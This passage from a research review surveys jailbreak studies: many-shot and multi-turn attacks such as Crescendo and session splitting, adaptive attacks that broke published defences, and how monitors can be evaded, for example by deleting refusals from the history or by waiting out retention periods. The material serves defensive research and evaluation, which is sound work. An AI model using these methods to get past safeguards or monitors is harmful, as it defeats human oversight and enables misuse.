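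These figures are rates of inappropriate replies, so lower is better. Fine-tuning also flattened the power-law curve, which the 2024 training had not done. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels in their training data. Without those labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

However, the curve still sloped downwards on harmful questions from the training source. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on them at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, though their experiments stopped at 8,192 tokens. For these questions, the result may be the same kind of delay that Anil and colleagues found, but much longer.

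Input sanitisation may also work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it was too weak to follow unfamiliar speaker labels. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the slope stayed about the same and the attack seemed to become more effective.

The side effects were mostly mild. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and it did equally well on an artificial task that it could solve only by learning from examples. This is weak evidence that fixing the vulnerability need not damage in-context learning. In long, harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23% of the time.

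### How examples override training

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and Potts propose a rival formula based on Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability given new evidence. They trained models to suppress an unwanted ability, then used examples in the prompt to bring it back. Their formula accurately predicted the conditions under which the ability returned.

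In the simplest version of this idea, training lowers the starting odds that the model will behave as an assistant that always complies, and each example raises them. Suppose training divides those odds by 1,000 and each example doubles them. Ten more examples then cancel the effect of training, because 2^10 is 1,024. Under this simple model, the attacker needs a fixed number of extra examples after training, whereas under the power law the attacker needs a multiple of the original number, which would usually be much better for the defender. Arora and colleagues report that their formula is as accurate as existing laws on GPT-2, an early language model, so a good fit to the data may not be enough to show which formula is right.

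Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined the internal states of two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They placed increasing numbers of examples before the same harmful question. With one example, the internal state for the question resembled those for harmful requests, and the model refused. The state shifted steadily as they added examples, and with 16 it resembled those for harmless requests. Researchers at Microsoft had seen a similar change during Crescendo conversations.

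Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They treat the examples as a small disturbance and find that it pushes the model's internal state in the same direction as training on the same questions and answers would. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. The approximation is less reliable when the disturbance is large, as it may be in a successful attack.

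### Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

The most effective defence in the 2024 paper changed the prompt before it reached the model. Anil and colleagues added a warning before the user's text, saying that the question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. This cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% for prompts with 205 examples. The main text describes the test requests as deception requests, while an appendix describes 256 requests from all the misuse categories.

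Another defence put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, at the start of the prompt. This lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the refusals' position may explain this better than their small number relative to the 205 compliant answers. Without a defence, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time. Adding a single refused question lowered the rate to 58.0% when it was at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the very end. If Claude 2.0 behaved similarly, the reminder after the question probably lowered the success rate more than the warning before it did.

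Neither defence requires retraining the model. Anil and colleagues did not measure how their warnings affected ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues found that their added refusal raised false refusals by at most 1.6 percentage points on two test sets. However, they tested it only against existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way to make the model disregard it.

### Warning other developers

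Anthropic shared details of the attack confidentially with researchers at universities and rival AI companies before it published its post on 2 April 2024. According to the paper, this included a disclosure meeting with many language model providers, where the team presented its findings on the attack and on defences. Anthropic had also added some mitigations to its own systems. It did not disclose how much notice the other companies received.

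Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing an attack that it could not fully prevent. The method was simple, and shorter versions were already in the research literature, so others would probably discover it soon. More researchers working on the problem might find a fix sooner. Anthropic also judged that the models available in 2024 did not pose catastrophic risks, so it was better to expose the weakness then than after models became more capable. This last argument would be harder to make for a model that could help with a biological weapon.

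### Results on later models

Chen and colleagues report some of the most recent many-shot results. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and Crescendo for comparison.

| Target | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, refusal added at the end | Crescendo, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% |
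| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% |

The two commercial models resisted many-shot prompts much better than the small open ones, even though the 2024 results suggested that larger models would be more vulnerable. They were still far more vulnerable to Crescendo than to many-shot prompts. Their developers may have trained them against many-shot attacks or placed filters in front of them, but the experiment cannot show which.

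It is unclear how many examples were used to produce these rates. Chen and colleagues label the table as using 32, but elsewhere they give Qwen2.5 7B a rate of 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. In that second test, the rates at 256 examples were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Rates near 10% are low, but an attacker can try again with different examples.

Results from other tests vary widely. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, many-shot prompts succeeded 12.5% of the time on a Mistral model and were "highly effective" on Gemini Flash. The attack appears weaker on well-defended commercial models than it was in 2024, but none of these many-shot tests includes a frontier model released in 2026, so they don't show how the newest models respond to a prompt that fills a million-token window.

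*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines a different long-context weakness. It scatters harmless-looking fragments of a harmful request through a long text, so the model must combine them before it can recognise the aim. The study holds the length constant to separate this effect from many-shot attacks. It also cites an earlier benchmark, LongSafetyBench, which found that safety declined substantially across long-context models.

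Long inputs can cause problems for the filters too. *LongGuard* (2026) analyses why safety guardrails fail on long contexts and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. Many-shot prompts show the filter all their harmful text at once, but this helps a defender only if the filter can detect that text in a very long input. Testers therefore need to check the filter at the same prompt lengths as the model, including the longest the product accepts.

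## A classification of multi-turn attacks, and what the extra turns add

Crescendo is one of at least 45 published methods for jailbreaking a model over several exchanges. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 10 August 2026 and classified all 45 in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises a field's existing results). They left out many-shot jailbreaking because its dialogue is invented and arrives in a single message.

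Li and colleagues group attacks by how the attacker distributes the harmful aim, because that determines how much text a monitor must process before the aim becomes visible. Earlier surveys mostly grouped attacks by their wording or the attacker's access. Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge, which is given the forbidden request and scores the outcome for a researcher, from the monitor, which runs inside the product and has only the text the company passes to it, without being told what the user is after.

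Turn scope covers the current message or reply and its immediate surroundings. Session scope covers one whole conversation. Cross-session scope covers several conversations that the company has linked, including parallel versions of the same conversation.

### Four overlapping classes

| Class | What the attacker spreads out | Scope a monitor usually needs | Examples | Methods in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
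| Dialogue escalation | The build-up to a request, over one conversation | Session | Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | Successive approaches to one fixed goal | Session | Crescendo, X-Teaming | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | A search, over parallel versions of a conversation | Cross-session (linked branches) | Tempest | 8 |
| Session splitting | Parts of the task, over separate conversations | Cross-session (linked sessions) | Prompt, Divide, and Conquer | 3 |

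The last column adds up to more than 45 because a method can belong to several classes. Two reviewers agreed on the labels for 40 methods and settled the other five by discussion, so the boundaries between classes are fairly clear but not sharp.

In dialogue escalation, earlier turns change how later ones are interpreted. One example is the bookshop customer who asks about the opening chapter, then the middle, then the last speaker. The class also includes attacks that split a question into harmless-looking pieces within one conversation.

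Strategy refinement methods differ in how they plan the attack. Some follow a schedule written in advance, some adjust their choices according to a score, and some use a language model to work out why the last message failed. X-Teaming divides this work among several models. Crescendo belongs to both classes because it builds up context and adapts to each reply.

In trajectory branching, the attacker runs several versions of a conversation and uses what happens in one to steer the others. Sending several unrelated prompts doesn't count. Tempest implements branching as a tree search. Each branch may look like an ordinary chat, perhaps with a refusal in it, so the monitor has to detect that the branches share a target or a beginning.

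Session splitting leaves even less for a guardrail to detect, because the attacker spreads the request across separate chats. The customer asks in one chat who attends the funeral and in another who inherits the house, then works out the ending from the two answers. Prompt, Divide, and Conquer applies the same idea to computer code. An output filter may catch the last reply in a Crescendo attack, but after a split attack the complete answer may exist only on the attacker's computer.

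An attack that needs several turns to succeed can sometimes be detected from a single turn. Li and colleagues list six multi-turn attacks that a turn-scope monitor could expose. Another 28 methods need a monitor with session scope, and 11 need one with cross-session scope.

### What the ablations found

Multi-turn attacks with a carefully planned build-up also tend to involve longer conversations and more queries, so they might work because of how the attacker arranges the messages or simply because there are more of them. Li and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and hold the rest fixed. In every ablation, GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, and a request counted as broken if any reply within the turn limit scored at least 4.

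The first ablation used Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. The researchers ran it on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with a limit of ten turns. In one control, they asked the harmful question directly. In the other, called persistence, they asked it again with minor rewording after each refusal, up to ten times, without any harmless build-up.

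| Target | Direct request | Persistence | Foot-in-the-Door | Ceiling for ten independent direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence, which rewords the request ten times, gained 2 to 6 points over a single direct request. Foot-in-the-Door, which builds up to the request, beat persistence by 35 to 59 points.

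It is less clear whether this rules out repeated attempts as the explanation. The last column applies the formula for repeated attempts to the direct rates, which gives a ceiling because requests differ in difficulty. Foot-in-the-Door stayed below that ceiling on three of the four targets and exceeded it by only 4 points on the fourth. Persistence fell far short of it, but its retries appear to have taken place within one growing conversation, with the model's earlier refusals still in context. Ten fresh conversations might have worked better for the attacker, or they might have failed on the same hard requests each time. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

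The second ablation changed only the order of the lead-up questions, keeping the number of turns the same in all three conditions. It used the MRCJ method with 50 final questions from AdvBench and a dataset that labels questions by how harmful they are.

| Target | Steadily more harmful | Mild questions throughout | Mixed levels in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
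| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

The rising order came first or tied for first on every model, but it had a wide lead over both controls only on Llama 3. Each rate is based on 50 questions, so its 8-point lead on ChatGLM amounts to four questions. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked as well as the rising order, and random order did much worse. Order evidently matters on those models, but escalation works no better than a harmless build-up.

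Next, the researchers fixed the number of steps and the final level of harmfulness, and varied only the size of each increase. Across seven schedules, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. Even steps had the highest average across all the models, at 90%, although other schedules did better on some of them. Some of the variation may come from the set-up, because a steadily rising schedule used in both experiments scored 82% and then 68% on Llama 3, and 74% and then 96% on ChatGLM.

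Two more ablations tested parts of a stronger attack, ActorAttack, which approaches each request through several storylines and builds a chain of reasoning towards the goal within each. More storylines helped on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to a better chance of finding one storyline that works, which is a form of repeated attempts. Removing the reasoning chains lowered success substantially on all three models.

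For strategy refinement, the researchers built three versions of X-Teaming, each limited to seven turns and the same number of retries.

| Target | Fixed plan | Plan chosen by score | Plan revised by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Adaptive planning helped on every target. The versions differ in several ways, including whether the attacker has one plan or a pool of them, so the gain can't be attributed to any single feature.

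Li and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends more on how the attacker organises the harmful aim than on matched increases in context length or query count. The evidence for this is strongest in the comparison between Foot-in-the-Door and persistence. For MRCJ, the support varies by model, and that test used only fairly old open models.

They did not test branching or splitting, because they found no implementation whose parts they could vary cleanly. Their case for linking sessions rests on a reasonable analysis of how those attacks work, but they have not measured how many split attacks a cross-session monitor would catch or how many innocent users it would flag.

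### More turns or more attempts?

Each extra turn in a multi-turn test is another chance to succeed. Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or a larger search budget. *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated sampling may largely explain why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed, according to the summary in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026). If so, a company could learn nearly as much by sending single prompts many times as by simulating long conversations.

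Novikova and colleagues dispute this using their own attack. When a message makes no progress, the attacking program removes the exchange from the conversation the target processes, but keeps a short note of what failed and why. They compared it with Crescendo, ActorAttack and GOAT on six older models. Every method had 20 queries per run, and removed exchanges counted towards that limit.

On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, one run of the new attack succeeded 24.4% of the time. The best competing attack reached 15.6% with five runs, or up to 100 queries. The new attack also had a higher success rate with fewer attempts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, but not on the two Claude models or Llama 3 8B. Extra sampling therefore cannot explain its lead on the three models where it did better.

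The team's ablation is more informative about why. All four versions had the same query budget, and the scores average two pairings of a target and a test set:

| Version of the attack | Success within five runs |
|---|---|
| Removes failed exchanges and keeps notes on them | 51.1% |
| Removes them and receives an explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
| Removes them and remembers nothing | 36.1% |
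| Keeps notes but leaves failed exchanges in the conversation | 35.6% |

An attacker who remembered earlier failures did about 12 to 15 points better than one who retried without remembering them, which is hard to explain if every retry is an independent draw. But about half of the attack's messages were removed, and Novikova and colleagues describe the process as limited rejection sampling with memory.

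Novikova and colleagues compare one multi-turn attack with other multi-turn attacks. Their experiments show that learning from failure helps, but not whether the learning has to happen over a conversation, since a single-turn attacker can also remember what failed. They list a comparison with the best of many single prompts, at a matched budget, as future work.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn methods. The table gives their success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with one attempt per request. The last row gives results for a small attacking model that the researchers trained against Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

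| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Attacker trained by He and colleagues | Multi-turn | 90.6% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

AutoDAN-Turbo beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on the first two targets, so extra turns don't guarantee a stronger attack. On gpt-oss-20b, which resisted single prompts almost completely, X-Teaming still succeeded on more than a third of the requests. Extra turns may matter most against models that resist single prompts well. However, the number of queries in one "attempt" can vary widely, and these figures don't adjust for that.

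However, research on how attacks are delivered suggests that a target may not need separate turns once the text of the attack exists. In *M2S* (2025), Ha, Kim and colleagues rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers as single structured prompts and report that these preserved the attacks' effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues had similarly found that a Crescendo conversation produced almost the same internal state when they pasted it into one message. The attacker may still have needed separate turns to produce the text, because each message could respond to a reply.

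### Which turns a successful attack needs

He and colleagues tested individual turns by deleting them. They took a finished attack, removed one exchange other than the last, kept the attacker's final message unchanged and let the target answer it again. They called the removed turn critical if a previously successful attack now failed, and redundant if it still succeeded.

In successful attacks, 47.1% of the tested turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn usually changed nothing, but 5.9% of turns had apparently prevented the attack from succeeding.

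Successful attacks also tended to open with messages that a safety classifier rated safe and to become more harmful later. Failed attacks either made the harmful aim clear too early or stayed harmless too long. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed whole beginnings instead of single turns. They took the last k messages of an attack, sent them unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write all its replies afresh. The smallest k that recovers the original score, within a set tolerance, is the effective horizon. They report it as a share of the original length:

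effective-horizon ratio = fewest final messages that recover the score ÷ messages in the original attack

A ratio of 1 means that the attack needed its entire history. Wei and colleagues measured the ratio for X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B and for TROJail, a trained attacker, against Llama 3.1 8B. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. A larger run of X-Teaming with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51, or about two and a half of the five messages.

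For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68. Each attack's value can only be 0.5 or 1, so more than half of these attacks worked from the final message alone. A benchmark that classifies those attacks as "multi-turn" overstates the first turn's contribution.

Both studies arrive at roughly half, but they measure different things. Suppose two early messages establish the same harmless pretext. Deleting either one changes nothing, so both count as redundant under He and colleagues' deletion test. Deleting both breaks the attack, so at least one must be kept under Wei and colleagues' horizon test. Suppose instead that only the first of five messages matters to the last. Three turns are then redundant under the deletion test, but the attack needs all five under the horizon test.

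Chance affects the two results in opposite directions. The test by He and colleagues compares a newly drawn answer with the original success, which makes turns look more critical than they are. If the final message succeeds only 70% of the time with the full conversation in place, deleting a useless turn will still appear to break the attack 30% of the time. Wei and colleagues look for the shortest version that works, which makes the necessary history look shorter than it is. If each of the four shorter versions of a five-turn attack had an independent 30% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give firmer estimates.

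They also tested whether old history helps an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded. After five failed turns on HarmBench requests, the attacker got up to five more. Across six targets, continuing X-Teaming from the full conversation raised its success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points, while restarting from the shortest history that recovered the best score so far raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the recent models tested, the final success rate was 22.0% with the full conversation and 33.9% with the shortened history.

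Extra history made these attacks less effective, which is evidence against the idea that a long conversation weakens a model's guardrails merely by being long. The comparison equalises the number of added turns but not the total number of queries, because finding the short history requires its own replays. Some of the short history's benefit may therefore come from extra sampling.

All of this is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim about organisation, because a short run of well-chosen messages at the end could account for most of the effect they measured. A short horizon also doesn't show that the attacker could have skipped the early turns. Wei and colleagues stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it, and the discarded messages may have taught the attacker what to ask later.

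### An experiment that could settle it

No study here compares a multi-turn attack with the best single-turn attack at an equal total budget. A decisive experiment would use the same requests, target, judge and attacking model throughout. It would also limit every condition to the same number of replies and the same amount of text:

- the plain request, repeated in fresh conversations;
- single prompts in fresh conversations, rewritten by an attacker that remembers earlier failures;
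- a multi-turn attack by the same attacker with the same memory;
- the messages from that multi-turn attack, in shuffled order;
- those messages in their original order, combined into one prompt.

If repeated attempts explain the results, the first condition should approach the third as the budget grows. If learning from failure explains them, the second should match the third while the first lags behind. If the third stays ahead of both, that would mean the conversation itself contributes something. The shuffled condition would then test whether order matters, and the combined one whether the target has to receive the messages separately.

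The researchers would need to run each request many times and plot success against budget, because a single cut-off could favour either single prompts or conversations. The most informative requests would be those that never succeed in hundreds of single prompts but regularly succeed in conversation. The researchers would also need to correct for the judge's false alarms.

The answer affects where a defender should spend money. If multi-turn attacks succeed mainly because they give the attacker fresh attempts, account monitoring and limits on retries should help most. If they succeed mainly because earlier turns build up to the harmful request, the monitor needs access to the conversation.

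### The cost of a wider view

Li and colleagues say that tests of branching and splitting attacks should state how the monitor links conversations and what drawbacks this has. The first difficulty is getting an accurate record of the conversation. Through a developer interface, the customer's software normally sends the history with each new message and can leave out a refusal, as Novikova and colleagues' attacker does. A session-scope monitor that relies on this history receives only the attacker's edited version. Novikova and colleagues suggest that companies keep their own records of refused exchanges, which supplies the missing refusals but requires storing data that the customer has chosen to drop.

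Privacy becomes a greater problem as the scope widens. A turn-scope classifier can score a message and discard it. A session-scope monitor must hold the conversation, or a summary of it, until the conversation ends. A cross-session monitor must keep some record after that and link it to a person. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. If a system links those conversations to look for weapons research, anyone else who gains access to it, including a thief or a court, can see them linked together.

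Retention periods also limit what a monitor can detect. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, an attacker can wait 31 days before asking for the next part. Keeping a short risk score instead of the full text exposes less, but a note that someone "asked about toxins" is still sensitive, and the person may find it hard to challenge once the conversation has been deleted. A company that has promised a business customer not to store prompts may be unable to link sessions. An attacker can also open several accounts, which pushes the company towards matching payment details or devices. Or the attacker can divide the task between two companies so that neither has all the parts.

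If a monitor rereads the whole conversation at each turn, the computation it needs grows faster than the conversation. In a chat of 20 equally long exchanges, it processes 210 exchanges' worth of text, compared with 20 if it reads each exchange once. Li and colleagues propose updating a risk assessment as each turn arrives and stepping up the review once the evidence passes a threshold. This could require much less computation, though an early mistake in the running assessment might persist.

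Training such a monitor may take fewer resources than expected. Wei and colleagues trained a defence that decides at each turn whether to pass or block a message. Rewarding each decision only for its immediate result worked almost as well as also counting rewards from the rest of the conversation, provided they adjusted the blocking threshold afterwards. The defence still read the whole dialogue, so this simpler reward makes training easier but doesn't reduce the loss of privacy.

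A wider scope can raise or lower false refusals. Context may show that an alarming question comes from a novelist writing a thriller. But linking sessions creates many more chances for coincidence. Someone with 50 saved conversations has 1,225 pairs of them. If a monitor wrongly found a dangerous connection in one pair out of 1,000, and these errors were independent, that person would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm about linked sessions may also do more harm, because the person could lose their account instead of having a single reply blocked.

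Attackers are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one user in 10,000 is attempting a split attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 110 innocent users for each attacker it caught. A company can reduce the burden by monitoring the widest context only for a small group, as OpenAI did when it widened the context for high-risk users. But it then depends on a narrower monitor to identify that group.

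## Testers who adapt to the defence

A developer can test a guardrail by collecting published jailbreaks and counting how many get through. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced people try to jailbreak four defences that had done well on tests of this sort, and the defences did badly. The study came from Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers.

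All four defences were retrained versions of Llama 3 8B. RR is the circuit-breaker training that Microsoft researchers later attacked with Crescendo, and CYGNET is a closed model that builds on similar ideas. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA works on the text the model produces.

The testers tried 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window. They could not inspect the model's internals or edit its replies. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first tester achieved only a partial break, a second started from scratch. A third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A break counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it. Most of the testers had worked on at least three frontier models before their release.

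The team also ran six automated attacks and combined their results, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. On the three open defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined score. On CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. The Scale AI team did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET, so those two figures come from different set-ups. Still, CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, and people broke it more often, so the automated tests ranked the two defences in the wrong order for anyone worried about human attackers.

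The comparison favoured the human testers. They could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful breaks took more than one message, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. Nobody had tuned the programs to the four defences either. The study therefore can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of the extra turns, and the team suggests a follow-up that limits people to one message. The study dates from 2024 and used a small model with no separate classifiers or account monitoring, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial product would perform in 2026.

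Human testers did less well in a second experiment, on a model whose developers had tried to remove its hazardous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found half an hour too short, so the team lifted the limit and let them work for 240 hours in total on 43 questions. They beat the combined automated score by 25.6 points, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defences. The team suspects that recovering such knowledge takes subject expertise as well as skill at jailbreaking.

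Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations as a public dataset. Developers can learn from it, but it is another fixed test, so a defence that blocks all 537 may still fail against testers who adapt to it.

### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

A fixed test measures how a defence does on average against a list:

fixed-test success rate = attacks on the list that get through ÷ attacks on the list

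An attacker needs only one attack that works, and it doesn't have to be on the list used for testing. A developer who trains a model on that list, or on a similar one, can reduce the success rate of the listed attacks to zero and still leave the attacker almost as well off as before.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of the ways to word a forbidden request. In a test that draws wordings at random, about 1% of attempts will succeed. Someone who tries 100 independent wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal, should need fewer tries.

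Fixed tests remain useful for checking that old weaknesses have not come back. OpenAI used one this way on GPT-6 Astra and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the tests do not measure how long it would take someone who studied Astra to get past its safeguards.

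### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The researchers tuned existing attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. In each method, the attacker proposes inputs, scores the system's responses, keeps the best inputs and revises them. Some of the automated attackers also had a description of the defence. The researchers checked the successes by hand, partly because one attacker had learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it.

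The study tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections. The adaptive attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, which adds a protective passage to the prompt. Its success rate against circuit breakers was 100%, whereas their developers had reported an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks. The study therefore provides broad evidence about prompt injection but much narrower evidence about jailbreaks, since neither RPO nor circuit breakers resembles the layered guardrails around a current commercial model.

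The injection results directly compare fixed and adaptive attacks. The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent comes across planted instructions. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard attack text, and the adaptive attacker was a search program with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence in place.

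| Defence | What it does | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
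| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack scored 0% with every defence and with none. The search program broke the undefended model in three scenarios out of four, so a developer who ran only the standard attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

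PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nobody knows whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were adjusted to interrupt fewer legitimate tasks. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini and appeared to help on GPT-5 Mini, though results varied widely between runs of the search. The researchers believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

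The 12 defences also exclude agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted text, so that a planted instruction can't change which actions they take. The researchers skipped these designs because the chosen attacks would nearly always fail against them. The designs suit only some tasks, but without them the study doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

### What the human contest added

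The same team ran a prompt injection contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was present. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and actions, revise their text and try again.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the program with the combined attempts of many people, often hundreds. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage seems to come from having many people with different ideas, which is a reason to open a bounty to many testers if the aim is to find at least one break.

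Nasr and colleagues write that entrants beat every challenge. However, their tables show a 0.0% success rate for submissions in a few cases, including two settings of GPT-5. The discrepancy may arise because the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the headline count required only the attacker's.

Even where people broke a defence, the success rate per attempt could be very low. Fewer than 1% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but the researchers count that combination as broken, just like one that failed on a third of attempts. They do so because they wanted to learn whether each defence could fail, and they say they were not studying how hard it was to break.

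Their search data nevertheless contain some information on difficulty. On Gemini, the median number of queries to a first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios the program never broke, so they understate PIGuard's effect. By this measure, Spotlighting added almost no work for the attacker, and PIGuard at least tripled it.

### The UK institute's tests

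The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, often with their cooperation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The forbidden information the testers obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

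The time the testers needed varied enormously. The report compares successive systems, kinds of request and companies, and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that Davies of UK AISI gave in the same month, puts approximate times on all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier system) | Over 7 hours (later system) |
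| One system, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the tester broke the earlier system with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later system took a new jailbreak and roughly 40 times as much expert effort. This is a real improvement in one of the most heavily defended subjects, but the comparison covers only two systems. UK AISI also warns that getting a model to comply doesn't show that the information is correct or that a novice could use it.

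The second comparison is useful because it holds the model constant. If greater intelligence made a model resistant, it should have done so equally for biology and other subjects. The gap between ten minutes and five hours better fits Davies's explanation that companies have spent their effort on classifiers and training for a narrow set of requests. In data from a public attack contest, UK AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

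Open-weight models did much worse. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any classifier that came with it, and the developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

In February 2026, UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on safety classifiers that learns only from whether each input is blocked. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against both the GPT-5 input classifier and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack in a bounty. The scores below measure how much of the specific technical detail the answers contained, on biology questions the attack had not used during its search.

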